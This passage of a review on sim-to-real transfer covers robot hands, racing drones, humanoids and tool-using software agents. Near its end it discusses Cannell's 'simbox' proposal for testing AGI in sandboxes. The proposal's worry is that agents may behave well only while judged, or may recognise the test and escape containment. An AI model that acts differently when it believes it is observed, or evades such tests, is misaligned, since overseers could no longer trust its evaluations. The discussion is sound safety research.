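Akkaya and colleagues point out another limit of automatic randomization: it can vary only what the simulator represents. Varying friction, for example, will never produce a screw hole. As a partial remedy, they let a second neural network interfere with the policy's actions and push on the cube. This network's weights were randomized every episode, so its interference followed a different pattern each time. In transfer between simulators, it worked better than an opponent trained to hinder the policy. They did not test its contribution separately on the real hand.

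The clearest ablation in the Rubik's Cube work tested whether randomizing the training images helped the robot locate the cube. A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation, and it learned entirely from computer-generated images. Without randomized lighting, colours and camera angles, its orientation error was 3.95 degrees on simulated images and 128.83 degrees on real ones, about the same as the average of 126 degrees expected from random guessing. Randomization raised the error on simulated images to 6.52 degrees but cut the error on real ones to 7.81 degrees. The unrandomized network had probably learned to rely on features of the simulated images that real photographs lack, though the team did not identify them.

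### What the policy's memory contains

In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the policy's memory contained information about the simulator. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could use the memory state to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, where guessing would be right half the time. The policy had never received the block's size as an input or been rewarded for estimating it, so it had to infer the size from how the block moved.

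When the simulators did not vary, a policy without memory learned the task just as fast and just as well as one with memory. This suggests that memory helped the policy trained with randomization mainly by letting it adapt to whichever simulator it was in.

A prediction like this shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it. The 2019 experiments gave decent evidence that the Rubik's Cube policy was using what it had stored. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy's first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through, leaving the physics unchanged, the next flips slowed down again. The memory held more about the cube's size than about its mass. Predictions of size were right more than 80% of the time, but predictions of mass only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters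 less when the hand moves the cube slowly.

All these measurements come from simulation. On the real hand, the team noticed that the policy dropped the cube more often early in a trial, but they did not measure the effect. This would fit a policy that was still learning about the cube. A policy that can tell one simulator from another might also be able to tell a simulator from the real world.

### DeXtreme: another hand and another simulator

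OpenAI used an expensive hand and thousands of processor cores, and other groups found its results hard to reproduce. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) at the chip company NVIDIA repeated the block task in *DeXtreme*, using a four-fingered Allegro Hand that costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. They used a different physics program and replaced motion capture with three ordinary cameras. Training took two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

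They too widened the ranges automatically. The range for the block's friction began at 0.3 to 0.9 times the standard value and ended at 0.01 to 1.6 times. In sets of ten trials on three different days, policies trained with automatic ranges averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive rotations, and one trial reached 112. With hand-set ranges, the averages were 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. Automatic randomization again raised the real score far more than the simulated one. In simulation, the two kinds of policy scored about 38 and 35, though the simulators in those tests may not have been equally varied.

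So the method works on more than one hand, but it again left a substantial gap between simulation and reality, and people still had to watch the robot and make changes. Handa and colleagues removed tape from the palm because the extra friction stopped the block from sliding. They made the finger movements smoother on the real hand than in training, to protect the hardware. When the vision network's estimates of the block's position were wrong, the team recreated those poses in simulation, generated more images of them and retrained the network. Its training therefore drew on real experience, although every image was artificial.

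Handa and colleagues also noticed that policies trained with identical randomization ranges, differing only in the random numbers used in training, could perform alike in simulation and quite differently on the real hand. They suspect that many different policies earn about the same simulated score, but only some of them transfer. They mention this as an observation and did not test it rigorously. If they are right, one successful policy is weak evidence of how often the same training would succeed, and researchers can't use simulated scores to tell which policies will transfer.

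### In-hand manipulation up to 2026

Reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main way to teach robot hands to reorient objects, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). Some recent systems add a neural network that uses data the real hand collects by itself to learn how each joint moves. This makes them more like the approach that succeeded with ANYmal's motors.

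Recent results are hard to compare because the tasks differ. The policy in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) turns a cube around one fixed axis, which is easier than reaching arbitrary target orientations. The policy in *PTLD* (2026) reorients objects by touch. To succeed, it had to come within 20 degrees of the target in simulation but only within about 30 degrees on the real hand, so the difference between the two success rates would not properly measure the sim-to-real gap.

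The established techniques can still fail. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the researchers measured their whole hardware setup and randomized the simulator, then tested several policies on a different robot hand, the LEAP Hand. The best policy averaged 2.0 consecutive cube reorientations over ten trials, and the researchers report a significant gap between simulation and reality.

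Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *EigenDEXplore*, returned to the DeXtreme task and changed how the policy explores. During training, a policy tries random variations on its current behaviour, usually varying each joint independently. Gupta and colleagues added variations that move several joints together, using patterns of human hand movement taken from video of people handling objects. In 40 real trials per method, the average number of consecutive rotations rose from 8.45 to 11.90.

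The averages in simulation were 8.8 and 12.3 rotations, so the gap between simulation and reality was less than half a rotation for both methods. That is much smaller than in the earlier results, but the comparison is rough because the simulated figures average five training runs in randomized simulators, while each real figure comes from a single policy. The policies were also much weaker than DeXtreme's, after about a fortieth as much practice as the DeXtreme policy with hand-set ranges.

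The same change in exploration had a larger effect on tool use. Gupta and colleagues trained an arm and hand to hammer, wipe, scoop and brush. With ordinary exploration, the policy tended to pinch a tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of the fingers beside it. The backs of the real hand's fingers had little grip, so the tool often slipped. With human-like exploration, the policy learned to hold tools with its fingertips and completed an average of 82% of each movement instead of 33%. The simulator was the same in both cases, but the fingertip policy had also done much better in simulation, reaching 14.1 goals in a row compared with 4.9. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning the task better rather than from relying less on the simulator's errors.

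## Champion-level drone racing: a simulator corrected with flight data from the track

Drone racers steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h, while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone whose policy learned to fly in simulation and then won races against three human champions. Like ANYmal's engineers, the team used real measurements to correct its simulator, but it corrected the model of the drone's perception as well as the model of its motion.

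### From camera images to motor commands

Swift's policy receives an estimate of the drone's position and motion instead of camera images. One program estimates the motion from the images and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. In fast flight the images blur and this estimate drifts, so a neural network also finds the corners of the gates in the images, and the drone compares them with a map of the track to work out its position. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, combines the two estimates.

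The policy then receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and 4 for its own previous action. It is a small network with two layers of 128 units. It outputs the total thrust and the desired rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same kind of command that human pilots give. Betaflight, a low-level controller on the drone, turns these commands into signals for the four motors.

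The simulator therefore had to reproduce Betaflight, including its behavior at the motors' limits. When one motor reaches its limit, Betaflight scales down all four signals to keep control of the drone's rotation. The simulated version predicted individual motor commands with less than 1% error. The team also modelled the battery, because the same command produces a lower motor speed as the voltage drops. Aerodynamic forces are hard to derive from first principles, so the team fitted a formula for them to motion-capture recordings of flights on the race track.

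The main terms of the reward were

r(t) = λ₁[d(t − 1) − d(t)] + λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴),

where d is the distance to the next gate, δ is the angle between the camera's axis and the gate, and the λs are constants. Other terms encouraged smooth commands and penalized crashes. The first term rewards progress, and the second is largest when the camera points straight at the gate. In reality, seeing the gate improves the position estimate. In a simulator that gives the policy its exact position, looking away costs nothing, so the designers used the reward to make up for something the simulator left out.

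Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones in parallel during training, for a total of 100 million steps, about as many as in the puck experiment. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation. They did not randomize the drone's physical properties.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Two sources of error remained. The real drone moved slightly differently from the simulated one, and its estimate of its own position and motion was imperfect. The team corrected for both in four steps:

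1. They trained a first policy in the simulator.
2. They flew it on the real track while a motion-capture system supplied its exact position. Three full runs gave about 50 seconds of data, which included the readings of the drone's own sensors.
3. They fitted residual models to the differences between the simulator and the recordings.
4. They added these models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

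The resulting policy flew with only the drone's own sensors and computer.

The errors in motion were largely repeatable, so a single best guess was enough. Given a simulated state and thrust command, the model finds the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded samples and uses their errors to predict the missing acceleration. The simulated drone then accelerates according to

dv/dt = g + R(f_prop + f_aero + f_res)/m,

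where g is gravity, R is the drone's orientation, m is its mass, and the three forces come from the propellers, the aerodynamic formula and the residual model.

The errors in perception were more random, so the team modelled them with nine Gaussian processes, one for each component of position, velocity and orientation. A Gaussian process fits a family of plausible curves to the data instead of a single curve. The team drew new curves from this family during training, so the policy trained on many patterns of drift consistent with the recordings. This is also a kind of randomization, but its width was based on recorded errors, whereas people chose the original ranges for the cube-turning hand.

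The recordings came from a policy that was already racing, whereas ANYmal's engineers recorded leg movements they had designed themselves. Measuring the simulator's errors where an optimized policy flies is a more direct way to contain exploitation. But the extra training changes the policy, which could then enter situations the recordings don't cover and exploit errors there.

Kaufmann and colleagues then repeated the correction. They flew the corrected policy on its own sensors, measured the remaining errors, and trained a third policy. In simulation, the second and third policies differed by only 0.09 metres in their distance from the gate centres and by 0.02 seconds in lap time. If the first correction had led the policy to a serious new exploit, it should have shown up in the second set of recordings, and retraining should have changed the policy's behaviour much more. This is good evidence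 that one correction was enough on this track.

### The races

The track had seven gates in a space 30 metres square and 8 metres high, and a race was three laps of 75 metres each. The human pilots had a week to practise, with drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
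| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |
| All | 25 | 15 | 17.956 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. Twenty-five races are too few to establish that Swift was the better racer, and beating a person does not measure the sim-to-real gap. Swift's speed is the evidence of containment. On average, the policy kept the drone closer to its physical limits than the human pilots did, so a generous safety margin cannot explain why it transferred. It also did this repeatedly, since Kaufmann and colleagues recorded 483 of its laps over a week.

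Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying slower. The collisions with opponents are understandable, since Swift had no information about the other drone and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid unnecessary risks.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe other limits. Swift had not learned to recover after a crash, while human pilots could hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked. Its perception relied on the track looking the same as in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The measured errors were specific to the track, drone and sensors, and measuring them required motion capture.

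### What happened without the corrections

The team compared Swift with three alternatives, but only in simulation. The first was a policy trained in a simple simulator with exact position estimates. The second was trained similarly, but with randomized dynamics and observations. The third used no learning. It computed the fastest possible path in advance and followed it with a conventional controller.

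Swift and the three alternatives all completed the track when the test simulator had simple physics and exact position estimates, and the precomputed path gave the fastest lap. When the team made either the aerodynamics or the position estimates realistic, none of the three alternatives could finish a lap. Swift finished under every combination, with slightly slower laps.

This test favoured Swift, which had trained with the same model that generated the realistic position errors. The simulated cube tests had favoured OpenAI's hand-set policy in a similar way. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was not entirely fair, so they also gave the alternatives the model of position errors. With simple aerodynamics, all three alternatives then got further round the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

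The ablation also removed more than the residual models, since the alternatives started from simpler physics than Swift did. Swift's first policy trained without residual models, and it completed full runs on the real track when motion capture supplied its position. The residual model of motion therefore wasn't essential to complete the track, though it may have made the policy faster or safer. Errors in perception were probably the larger obstacle.

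A policy could exploit those errors. If it always knows its exact position in simulation, it can save time by cutting close to the edge of a gate, which is risky on the real track, where its position estimate may be off. But the unfinished laps could equally mean that the policies were fragile because they had never had to deal with drift.

Later flights show that following a precomputed path can work on real tracks. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) flew a drone along such a path at up to 21.15 m/s. They used no residual models, and they flew one of their two tracks without motion capture. They planned the path for a maximum thrust of 3.8 times the drone's weight, although the drone could produce about 7 times its weight, which left room for errors in the model. Their best lap took 5.60 seconds, against 5.04 for a professional pilot. A cautious plan and better position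 estimates can evidently make up for some of the problems that made the precomputed path fail in Swift's simulated tests.

### Racing without motion capture

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a competition in which teams could not use Swift's method of correction. The organizers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and inertial sensors, and did not allow motion capture or precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which came from Delft University of Technology.

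Its policy was even smaller than Swift's, with three layers of 64 units, and it controlled the motors directly 500 times a second, so there was no need to simulate a low-level controller. The team estimated the drone's physical parameters from high-speed flights, then randomized them in training, by 15% to 50% for the fastest policy. They fitted no residual models. Randomization combined with measured starting values worked here on a real track, although randomization had failed in Swift's simulated comparison.

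Passing through a gate was also harder in simulation than in reality. The simulator treated the drone as a point and required it to pass through openings of roughly half a metre, whereas the real gates were 1.5 metres wide inside. A policy trained this way can't gain time by grazing the frame, and in reality it can miss the centre by some distance without crashing.

Even so, an early policy switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, which overheated the real motors. The equations of motion didn't include motor temperature, so this behaviour had no downside in simulation. It looks like exploitation, similar to ANYmal's sprint on power that its battery couldn't supply. In response, Bahnam and colleagues penalized large changes in the motor commands and did not change the simulator's physics.

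The Delft drone beat three human world champions in the knockout races. According to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026), no autonomous drone had previously defeated a human at an international racing event. The races were less one-sided than that suggests, because the official results give no finishing time for any of the three pilots in those heats, or for either drone in the final. But the Delft drone was much faster. It completed the two laps of its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the best times two of its human opponents recorded in other heats were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. It reached 28.23 m/s, compared with about 22 m/s for Swift on a smaller track.

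Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their policies 100 times in simulators with randomized parameters and compared the results with real flights on the same track. Average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates did not predict real crashes well. The simulator gave the policy accurate position estimates, while the real drone had to work out its position from a camera.

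One of those policies crashed in two of its seven flights. Hard turns and vibration had pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and its false readings had ruined the drone's estimate of its position. To fix this, the team ran the simulator's equations on the drone and used the predicted acceleration whenever the measured one was too far from it. The next three flights all succeeded, though that is a small sample.

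During the competition, the team trained several policies, tried them on the track, and raced the fastest against the human pilots. Each policy flew the real drone without further training, but real flights helped the team choose which one to race. The tournament result is therefore a less strict test of containment than the comparison of simulated and real lap times.

### Flying from images

Swift and the Delft racer both relied on a separate program to estimate the drone's position from camera images. A newer approach trains one policy to fly directly from the images. This removes the hand-built estimate, but the simulator must then produce realistic camera images.

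In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy from small colour images. Their method learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and then trains the policy on those predictions. Training took 240 hours. The policy flew a real drone at up to 9 m/s, and its path closely matched the simulated one, but its images came from a graphics program instead of a camera. The experiment shows that the policy could handle the drone's real motion, but it did not test whether the policy could handle real camera images.

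The policy also learned to keep the gates in view without being rewarded for it. When the team added two gates that the drone didn't have to fly through, the policy began to look at those as well. Swift had needed a special reward for keeping the gates in view because looking away did no harm in its simulator. This policy received only images from its simulator, so looking away deprived it of information and the special reward was unnecessary.

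In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) had a policy fly a drone using images from a real camera. A neural network reduces each image to a black-and-white mask showing only the gates, and the policy turns these masks, along with rotation and motor-speed readings, into motor commands. All the computation runs on the drone. The drone reached 21 m/s and accelerations of 6 g, comparable to the champion-level systems, even though the masks were often poor.

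The mask keeps lighting and background out of the policy's input, so the simulator doesn't have to get them right, which avoids much of the difficulty of simulating vision. This is the same kind of precaution as withholding the touch sensors from the cube-turning policy. SkyDreamer still has to deal with faulty masks, which makes its transfer more impressive than flight on rendered images.

SkyDreamer also estimates the angle of its camera as it flies, so the team did not have to recalibrate after every knock. As the battery drains, it estimates the highest speed the motors can still reach and adjusts its path. But like Swift, it learns to fly a known track with mapped gates.

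### Which of Swift's limits fell by 2026

The Delft team's victory showed that racing drones no longer need motion capture. However, the racers described here trained for, or planned around, a particular arrangement of gates, and none of these results shows a policy racing on a track it has never encountered.

Lighting remains a problem, though a smaller one. Bosello and colleagues report that their system worked under several lighting conditions. They needed as few as 80 hand-labelled images to prepare its vision network for a new track. In January 2026, however, Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the same institute's racing team, said that unfamiliar lighting could still affect the camera (quoted in Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*).

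Progress in racing alongside other drones has been uneven. In April 2025, the Delft drone could not detect other drones, and it flew into another team's drone in the four-drone race and finished third. The same laboratory won the top multi-drone race at the next championship, in January 2026, according to the organizers at A2RL. But Dajani describes a four-drone race at that event in which two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spun off course, and only one completed the track. Al Shehhi said that a nearby drone could disturb the sensors enough to make her team's drone lose control.

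Recovery after a crash remains a human advantage. In the January 2026 final, the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim raced against the drone that had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, built by TII Racing of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Each won four heats, and Kim won the ninth after the drone hit a gate and couldn't continue. The system that the institute published in 2025 followed a precomputed path, so if the team kept that design, its defeat is weak evidence about policies trained in simulation. Still, Al Shehhi said that her team trained its models with disturbances and sometimes discovered the problems only after a real race.

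## The view that containment is a general engineering method

Optimists credit the success of the walking robots, the cube-turning hand and the racing drone to one general method, which is to fix some of a simulator's errors and train the controller to tolerate the rest. The researchers whose work supports this view mostly make narrower claims. Theorists have proved that randomized training can succeed under certain conditions, roboticists have extended the method to new tasks, and some AI researchers want to train software agents in the same way.

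### Why randomized training can work

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats an adjustable simulator as a family of decision problems. They share the same states and actions, but each has its own rules for what happens next, for example because the friction differs. One of the problems is the real world, though nobody knows which. Each training episode uses one drawn at random, and the theory assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average score across the family.

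They measure the gap against the best possible real performance instead of the simulated score:

Gap(π) = V_real(π*) − V_real(π),

where V_real is the expected total reward in the real world and π* is the best possible policy there. A policy with a small gap of this kind may still score higher on average in simulation than in reality, because the real world may be one of the harder members of the family.

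Suppose that the family has M members, a trial lasts H steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so a policy can lose at most H points. Chen and colleagues prove that the randomized policy loses at most on the order of

D√(M³H log(MH)),

where D is a limit on how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other by the best route. The important part is √H. If trials become 100 times longer, the bound on the total loss grows only about tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks to about a tenth. For some families, no policy can avoid losses that grow with √H. If the simulators are easy to tell apart, the bound grows much more slowly, with powers of the logarithm of H.

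The proof begins with any policy that loses at most C points in every simulator. Its losses across the family add up to at most M × C. The randomized policy has the highest average score, so its losses can't add up to more than that. Even if all those losses occurred in the real world, it would lose at most M × C there. To complete the proof, Chen and colleagues construct a policy with a small C that explores, works out which simulators fit its experience, and acts accordingly.

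Such a policy needs memory. For example, two simulators might each have two levers, with only the left lever earning a point in one and only the right lever earning a point in the other. Without memory or any other clue to which simulator it is in, a policy can average no more than 50 points in 100 steps across the two. A policy with memory can try one lever and switch if it earns nothing, losing at most one point. The cube-turning hand also did much better with memory, which fits this account.

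The bound is far too loose to serve as a guarantee for a particular robot. With M = 100 and D = 10, and ignoring constant factors, a trial must last more than two billion steps before the bound falls below H, the most a policy could lose anyway. Engineers also usually draw parameters from continuous ranges, which give infinitely many simulators. The bound for that case grows as random draws become less likely to land close to the real world, as happens when dozens of parameters vary at once. The theory is more useful for explaining why randomization and memory work well together than for predicting how well they will work.

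The theory also requires the real world to belong to the family of simulators. Under that assumption, exploitation poses little danger, because a trick that works in one simulator out of a hundred adds little to the average score, and a trick that works in all of them also works in reality. The theory therefore doesn't cover errors that all the simulators share. Chen and colleagues describe calibration as the step that lets the randomized simulators cover reality, which is an argument for combining calibration with randomization.

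The theory also requires that a policy can always get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H. An arm can easily return to an earlier position, but a dropped cube or a crashed drone ends the trial, so the theory fits some of the best-known robot tasks poorly.

### New tasks in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots have provided much of the recent evidence. The robot in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) ran at up to 2.5 m/s, got over platforms up to 32 cm high and crossed 50 cm gaps, with no further training on hardware. During training, the researchers penalized it for stepping on the edges of stairs. Policies trained with and without this penalty climbed the simulated stairs every time. On real stairs, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and the other in 8. The difference is small, but the researchers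 recorded a robot slipping off an edge and falling, so the penalty probably helped.

In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a 1.3 m humanoid, to climb ladders using a depth camera. They recorded one reference motion on one ladder, then varied the ladder's angle, rung spacing and friction in simulation. On the real robot, a pretrained vision model cleaned up the depth images so that they looked more like the simulated ones, which left fewer differences for randomization to cover. The robot climbed up and down the original ladder within 20 seconds and also climbed two commercial ladders. The three ladders' angles were within five degrees of one another and their rung spacings within 2.5 cm, so the real-world test was narrower than "diverse ladders" suggests.

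Racket sports demand quick timing as well as balance. In *Humanoid Badminton* (2026), a robot trained in simulation with limited human motion data played 20 rallies against a person. It returned 89.4% of the shuttles, averaging 8.42 returns before a miss, and its longest run was 23. Motion capture tracked the shuttle and the robot, and there was no net. The table-tennis robot in *PACE* (2025) hit 29 of 31 served balls but made only 19 valid returns, a lower rate than in simulation. The researchers partly blame its ankles, whose mechanism differed from the simulated one.

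Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, restricted what the optimizer could try. They recorded five hours of strokes and footwork by five amateur players and trained a network to reproduce the movements from a numerical code, z. A second policy then learned to return balls by choosing codes. Left free, it could switch rapidly between ways of running, which looked jittery but still succeeded in simulation. So they limited its choice to

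z = μ + λσ tanh(a),

where μ is the typical code for the robot's current situation, σ is how much such codes vary, a is the policy's output and λ is a constant. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the policy can never move further than λσ from the typical code. The robot went on to sustain rallies with people. The jitter was not necessarily simulator exploitation, since it might have worked on the real robot too, but keeping the policy close to human movements also leaves it fewer ways to find a simulator's errors.

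In robotic grasping, the camera can be the main obstacle to sim-to-real transfer. *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) compares policies trained on different simulated depth images. Policies trained on perfect images, or on images with random noise, did reasonably well in simulation but never succeeded on the real arm. The policy trained with a learned model of the camera's noise succeeded in 97.5% of real attempts. This is strong evidence that the noise model mattered, and it shows that randomization can fail when it varies the wrong thing.

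*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) achieved transfer with only randomized noise, camera positions and object sizes. Its robot arm put an object in a basket in 23 of 25 attempts with a hand used to train the original simulation policy, and in 17 of 25 with a hand excluded from that training.

Training in simulation can compete with training on real data. A muscle-driven arm in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* learned table tennis entirely in simulation and returned real balls as well as an earlier policy that had trained on the real robot with virtual balls. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid that learned from 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of trials with changed positions and objects, against 23% after 100 real demonstrations. There were eight times as many simulated demonstrations in that comparison, but 100 simulated demonstrations were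 also about as good as 100 real ones in the standard setting.

The optimizer need not be reinforcement learning. In *RESET* (2026), a language model improves a robot's control program over two to eight rounds of simulated trials, starting from one demonstration. The researchers then ran the finished programs on four robots without editing them:

| Robot | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Real trials |
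|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 97% | 91% | 80 |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% | 80 |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% | 80 |
| Unitree G1 | 84% | 33% | 40 |

The researchers also recreated the layout of each real trial in the simulator and ran the same program. On the ARX LIFT2, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 90% of trials. Two unrelated sets of outcomes with similar success rates would match only about 66% of the time, so the simulator was predicting individual outcomes in addition to the average success rate. But the sim-to-real gap was 51 percentage points on the G1, the only one of the four robots without a fixed base.

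Reporting the best result can make transfer look more reliable than it is. For each of two humanoid tasks, *HuGo* (2026) tested the three programs with the highest simulated success. The best program succeeded in 93.3% of real trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to the simulated rates, but some of the other programs did worse than in simulation.

The roboticists' own generalizations are modest. *Closing the Reality Gap*, for example, describes its techniques as "broadly applicable" to commercial humanoid hands, a much narrower claim than one about all optimizers and simulators. The fixes also vary by task, ranging from a penalty for stepping on edges to a model of camera noise. Any general method here would be the procedure of finding and fixing errors, rather than a single technique. It is hard to know how often that procedure fails, because researchers are more likely to publish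 their successes.

### Extending the method to software agents

Liu and colleagues, who applied the sim-to-real gap to language-model agents, argue that agent researchers are rediscovering problems that roboticists have studied for years. The clean benchmark plays the part of the simulator, and deployment is the real world. They divide the gap into four kinds of mismatch and propose ways to imitate each one in testing and training:

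| Mismatch | Example in a robot | Example in a software agent | Proposed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy sensors | Requests with typing errors or in another language | Reword, misspell or translate requests |
| Action | Delayed or inaccurate movements | Several tools with similar names | Add duplicate and misleading tools |
| Transition | Wrong friction or mass | Timeouts and incomplete replies | Make tool calls fail or return partial data |
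| Reward | Costs missing from the simulated reward | A score that ignores fees and waiting time | Add fees and slower tools |

In Liu and colleagues' main example, a user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing. The agent interprets the request correctly and picks the right tool, but it enters the city's name in Chinese characters when the tool accepts only English, so the call fails. Liu and colleagues cite figures from a separate study by Luo and colleagues, in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. If English requests are the simulator and Chinese requests are reality, the gaps in success rate are 0.865 − 0.715 = 0.15 for GPT-5 and 0.945 − 0.535 = 0.41 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Someone choosing between the two models by their English scores would pick Qwen3-Next-80B, which did worse in Chinese.

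This is a clear sim-to-real gap, but it looks like fragility rather than simulator exploitation, because neither model seems to have gained its English score from an error in the benchmark. The obvious remedy is to train on requests in many languages while keeping the correct English entry the same. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of training but don't test it, and most of their paper is a research agenda.

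A related group, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), did run such an experiment in *AgentRobustBench*. They disturbed 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented software failure or earlier research. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, failed tool calls by about 30, and misleading names or cost labels by about 40. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy.

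Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on tasks disturbed in 16 of these ways, leaving out failed tool calls. It was about as accurate on undisturbed tasks as a model trained on clean tasks, and its average accuracy on disturbed tasks was higher, at 46.3% compared with 40.4%. The loss from failed calls also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. In those tests, the model gave up without trying again about 240 times, down from 380, though it made slightly more wrong calls. Its persistence carried over to a kind of problem it hadn't trained on, which is encouraging for the optimists, but about three quarters of the loss remained.

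The scoring may also overstate the benefit. A model earned full credit for repeating the correct call after a failure, even when the error message cited an authorization problem. In practice, retrying without new credentials would usually fail. A benchmark built to imitate deployment is also a simulator, and a model trained on it could learn to exploit its errors.

Phone-operating agents are similarly fragile. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) exposed eight of them to pop-ups, ignored taps and altered screen layouts, and the agents' success rates fell by 13 to 36 points. Changes to what the agents observed lowered success the most, although such changes had barely affected the tool-calling models. Disturbances that matter for one kind of agent may not matter for another, so their effects have to be measured for each kind. These experiments ran in a phone emulator and Zhou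 and colleagues' tests were also simulated, so neither study includes the test on a real system that made the robot results persuasive.

### Testing general agents inside simulations

The theorists, roboticists and agent researchers are concerned with performance and reliability, and they draw no conclusions about catastrophic risk. Jacob Cannell does draw such conclusions in the 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a "simbox" is a simulation sandbox. Cannell argues that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and that it would be "profoundly unwise" to test something probably more dangerous in the only real world there is.

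A simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a simulated world in which agents grow up, cooperate and compete. The simplest could be a text game run by a language model. Human judges score how much each agent acts on behalf of others. The agents never receive the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. In the hardest test, an agent that has gained power over its world must choose between keeping it and giving up its life to bring everyone else back. Magic replaces advanced technology, so the designers can test how agents handle dangerous inventions without teaching them real ones.

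Robot engineers transfer a trained policy, but Cannell would mostly transfer a design. Agents would usually stay in the simbox, and developers would use the most promising design to train a new agent for the real world. Cannell therefore thinks the simulated physics hardly matters, since a general agent can learn the rules of whatever world it is in. The weakness is that the test would cover only agents raised in a setting such as a fantasy village, and an agent raised on modern human knowledge may turn out very differently.

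Cannell does worry about misleading scores. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness is weak evidence of how it would act without a judge. This resembles simulator exploitation, because the high score would depend on a belief the agent might not hold in the real world. Cannell's solution is to design worlds without religions that judge kindness, and to keep the agents from learning concepts such as computation and simulation.

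This is in tension with randomized training. In Chen and colleagues' theory, a successful policy identifies which simulator it is in. Cannell's agents would have to learn about their world just as well without ever discovering that it is a test. Cannell thinks limiting their knowledge would be enough to prevent that discovery, and compares them to a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE, who could not have developed modern science alone.

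That is plausible for an agent that learns everything inside the simbox. But today's leading language models learn from human writing, which is full of references to computers and simulations. Cannell opposes giving untested AGI such knowledge, and accepts that a moderately superhuman agent with it might be hard to contain and could spoil the test. The proposal therefore depends on developers building AI in a very different way, and so far it has no experimental results.

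## The view that success is confined to narrow, well-modelled tasks

Many roboticists think walking and flying transferred from simulation to real robots because engineers could model almost all the physics that mattered. They expect much less from simulation when robots have to handle objects.

### Forces that the simulator leaves out

In a 2019 blog post discussing OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, the roboticist Alex Irpan wrote that he had once expected domain randomization to solve the whole sim-to-real problem, but grew more doubtful after trying it and talking to others who had. He objected that varying a simulator's parameters can't supply a force the simulator lacks, and gave the example of a pair of magnets in a simulator without magnetism.

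Suppose that each magnet weighs 50 grams, that they attract each other with a force of 0.5 newtons, and that the coefficient of friction with the table is 0.2. Friction can resist at most 0.2 × 0.05 × 9.8 ≈ 0.1 newtons, so each real magnet starts sliding towards the other with an acceleration of

(0.5 − 0.1)/0.05 = 8 m/s².

In the simulator, the only horizontal force is friction, which can't set a resting object in motion. The acceleration is therefore zero whatever mass and friction values the program draws, so every randomized simulator produces the same wrong result. Chen and colleagues' proof that randomized training can work doesn't apply, because it assumes that one of the simulators matches the real world.

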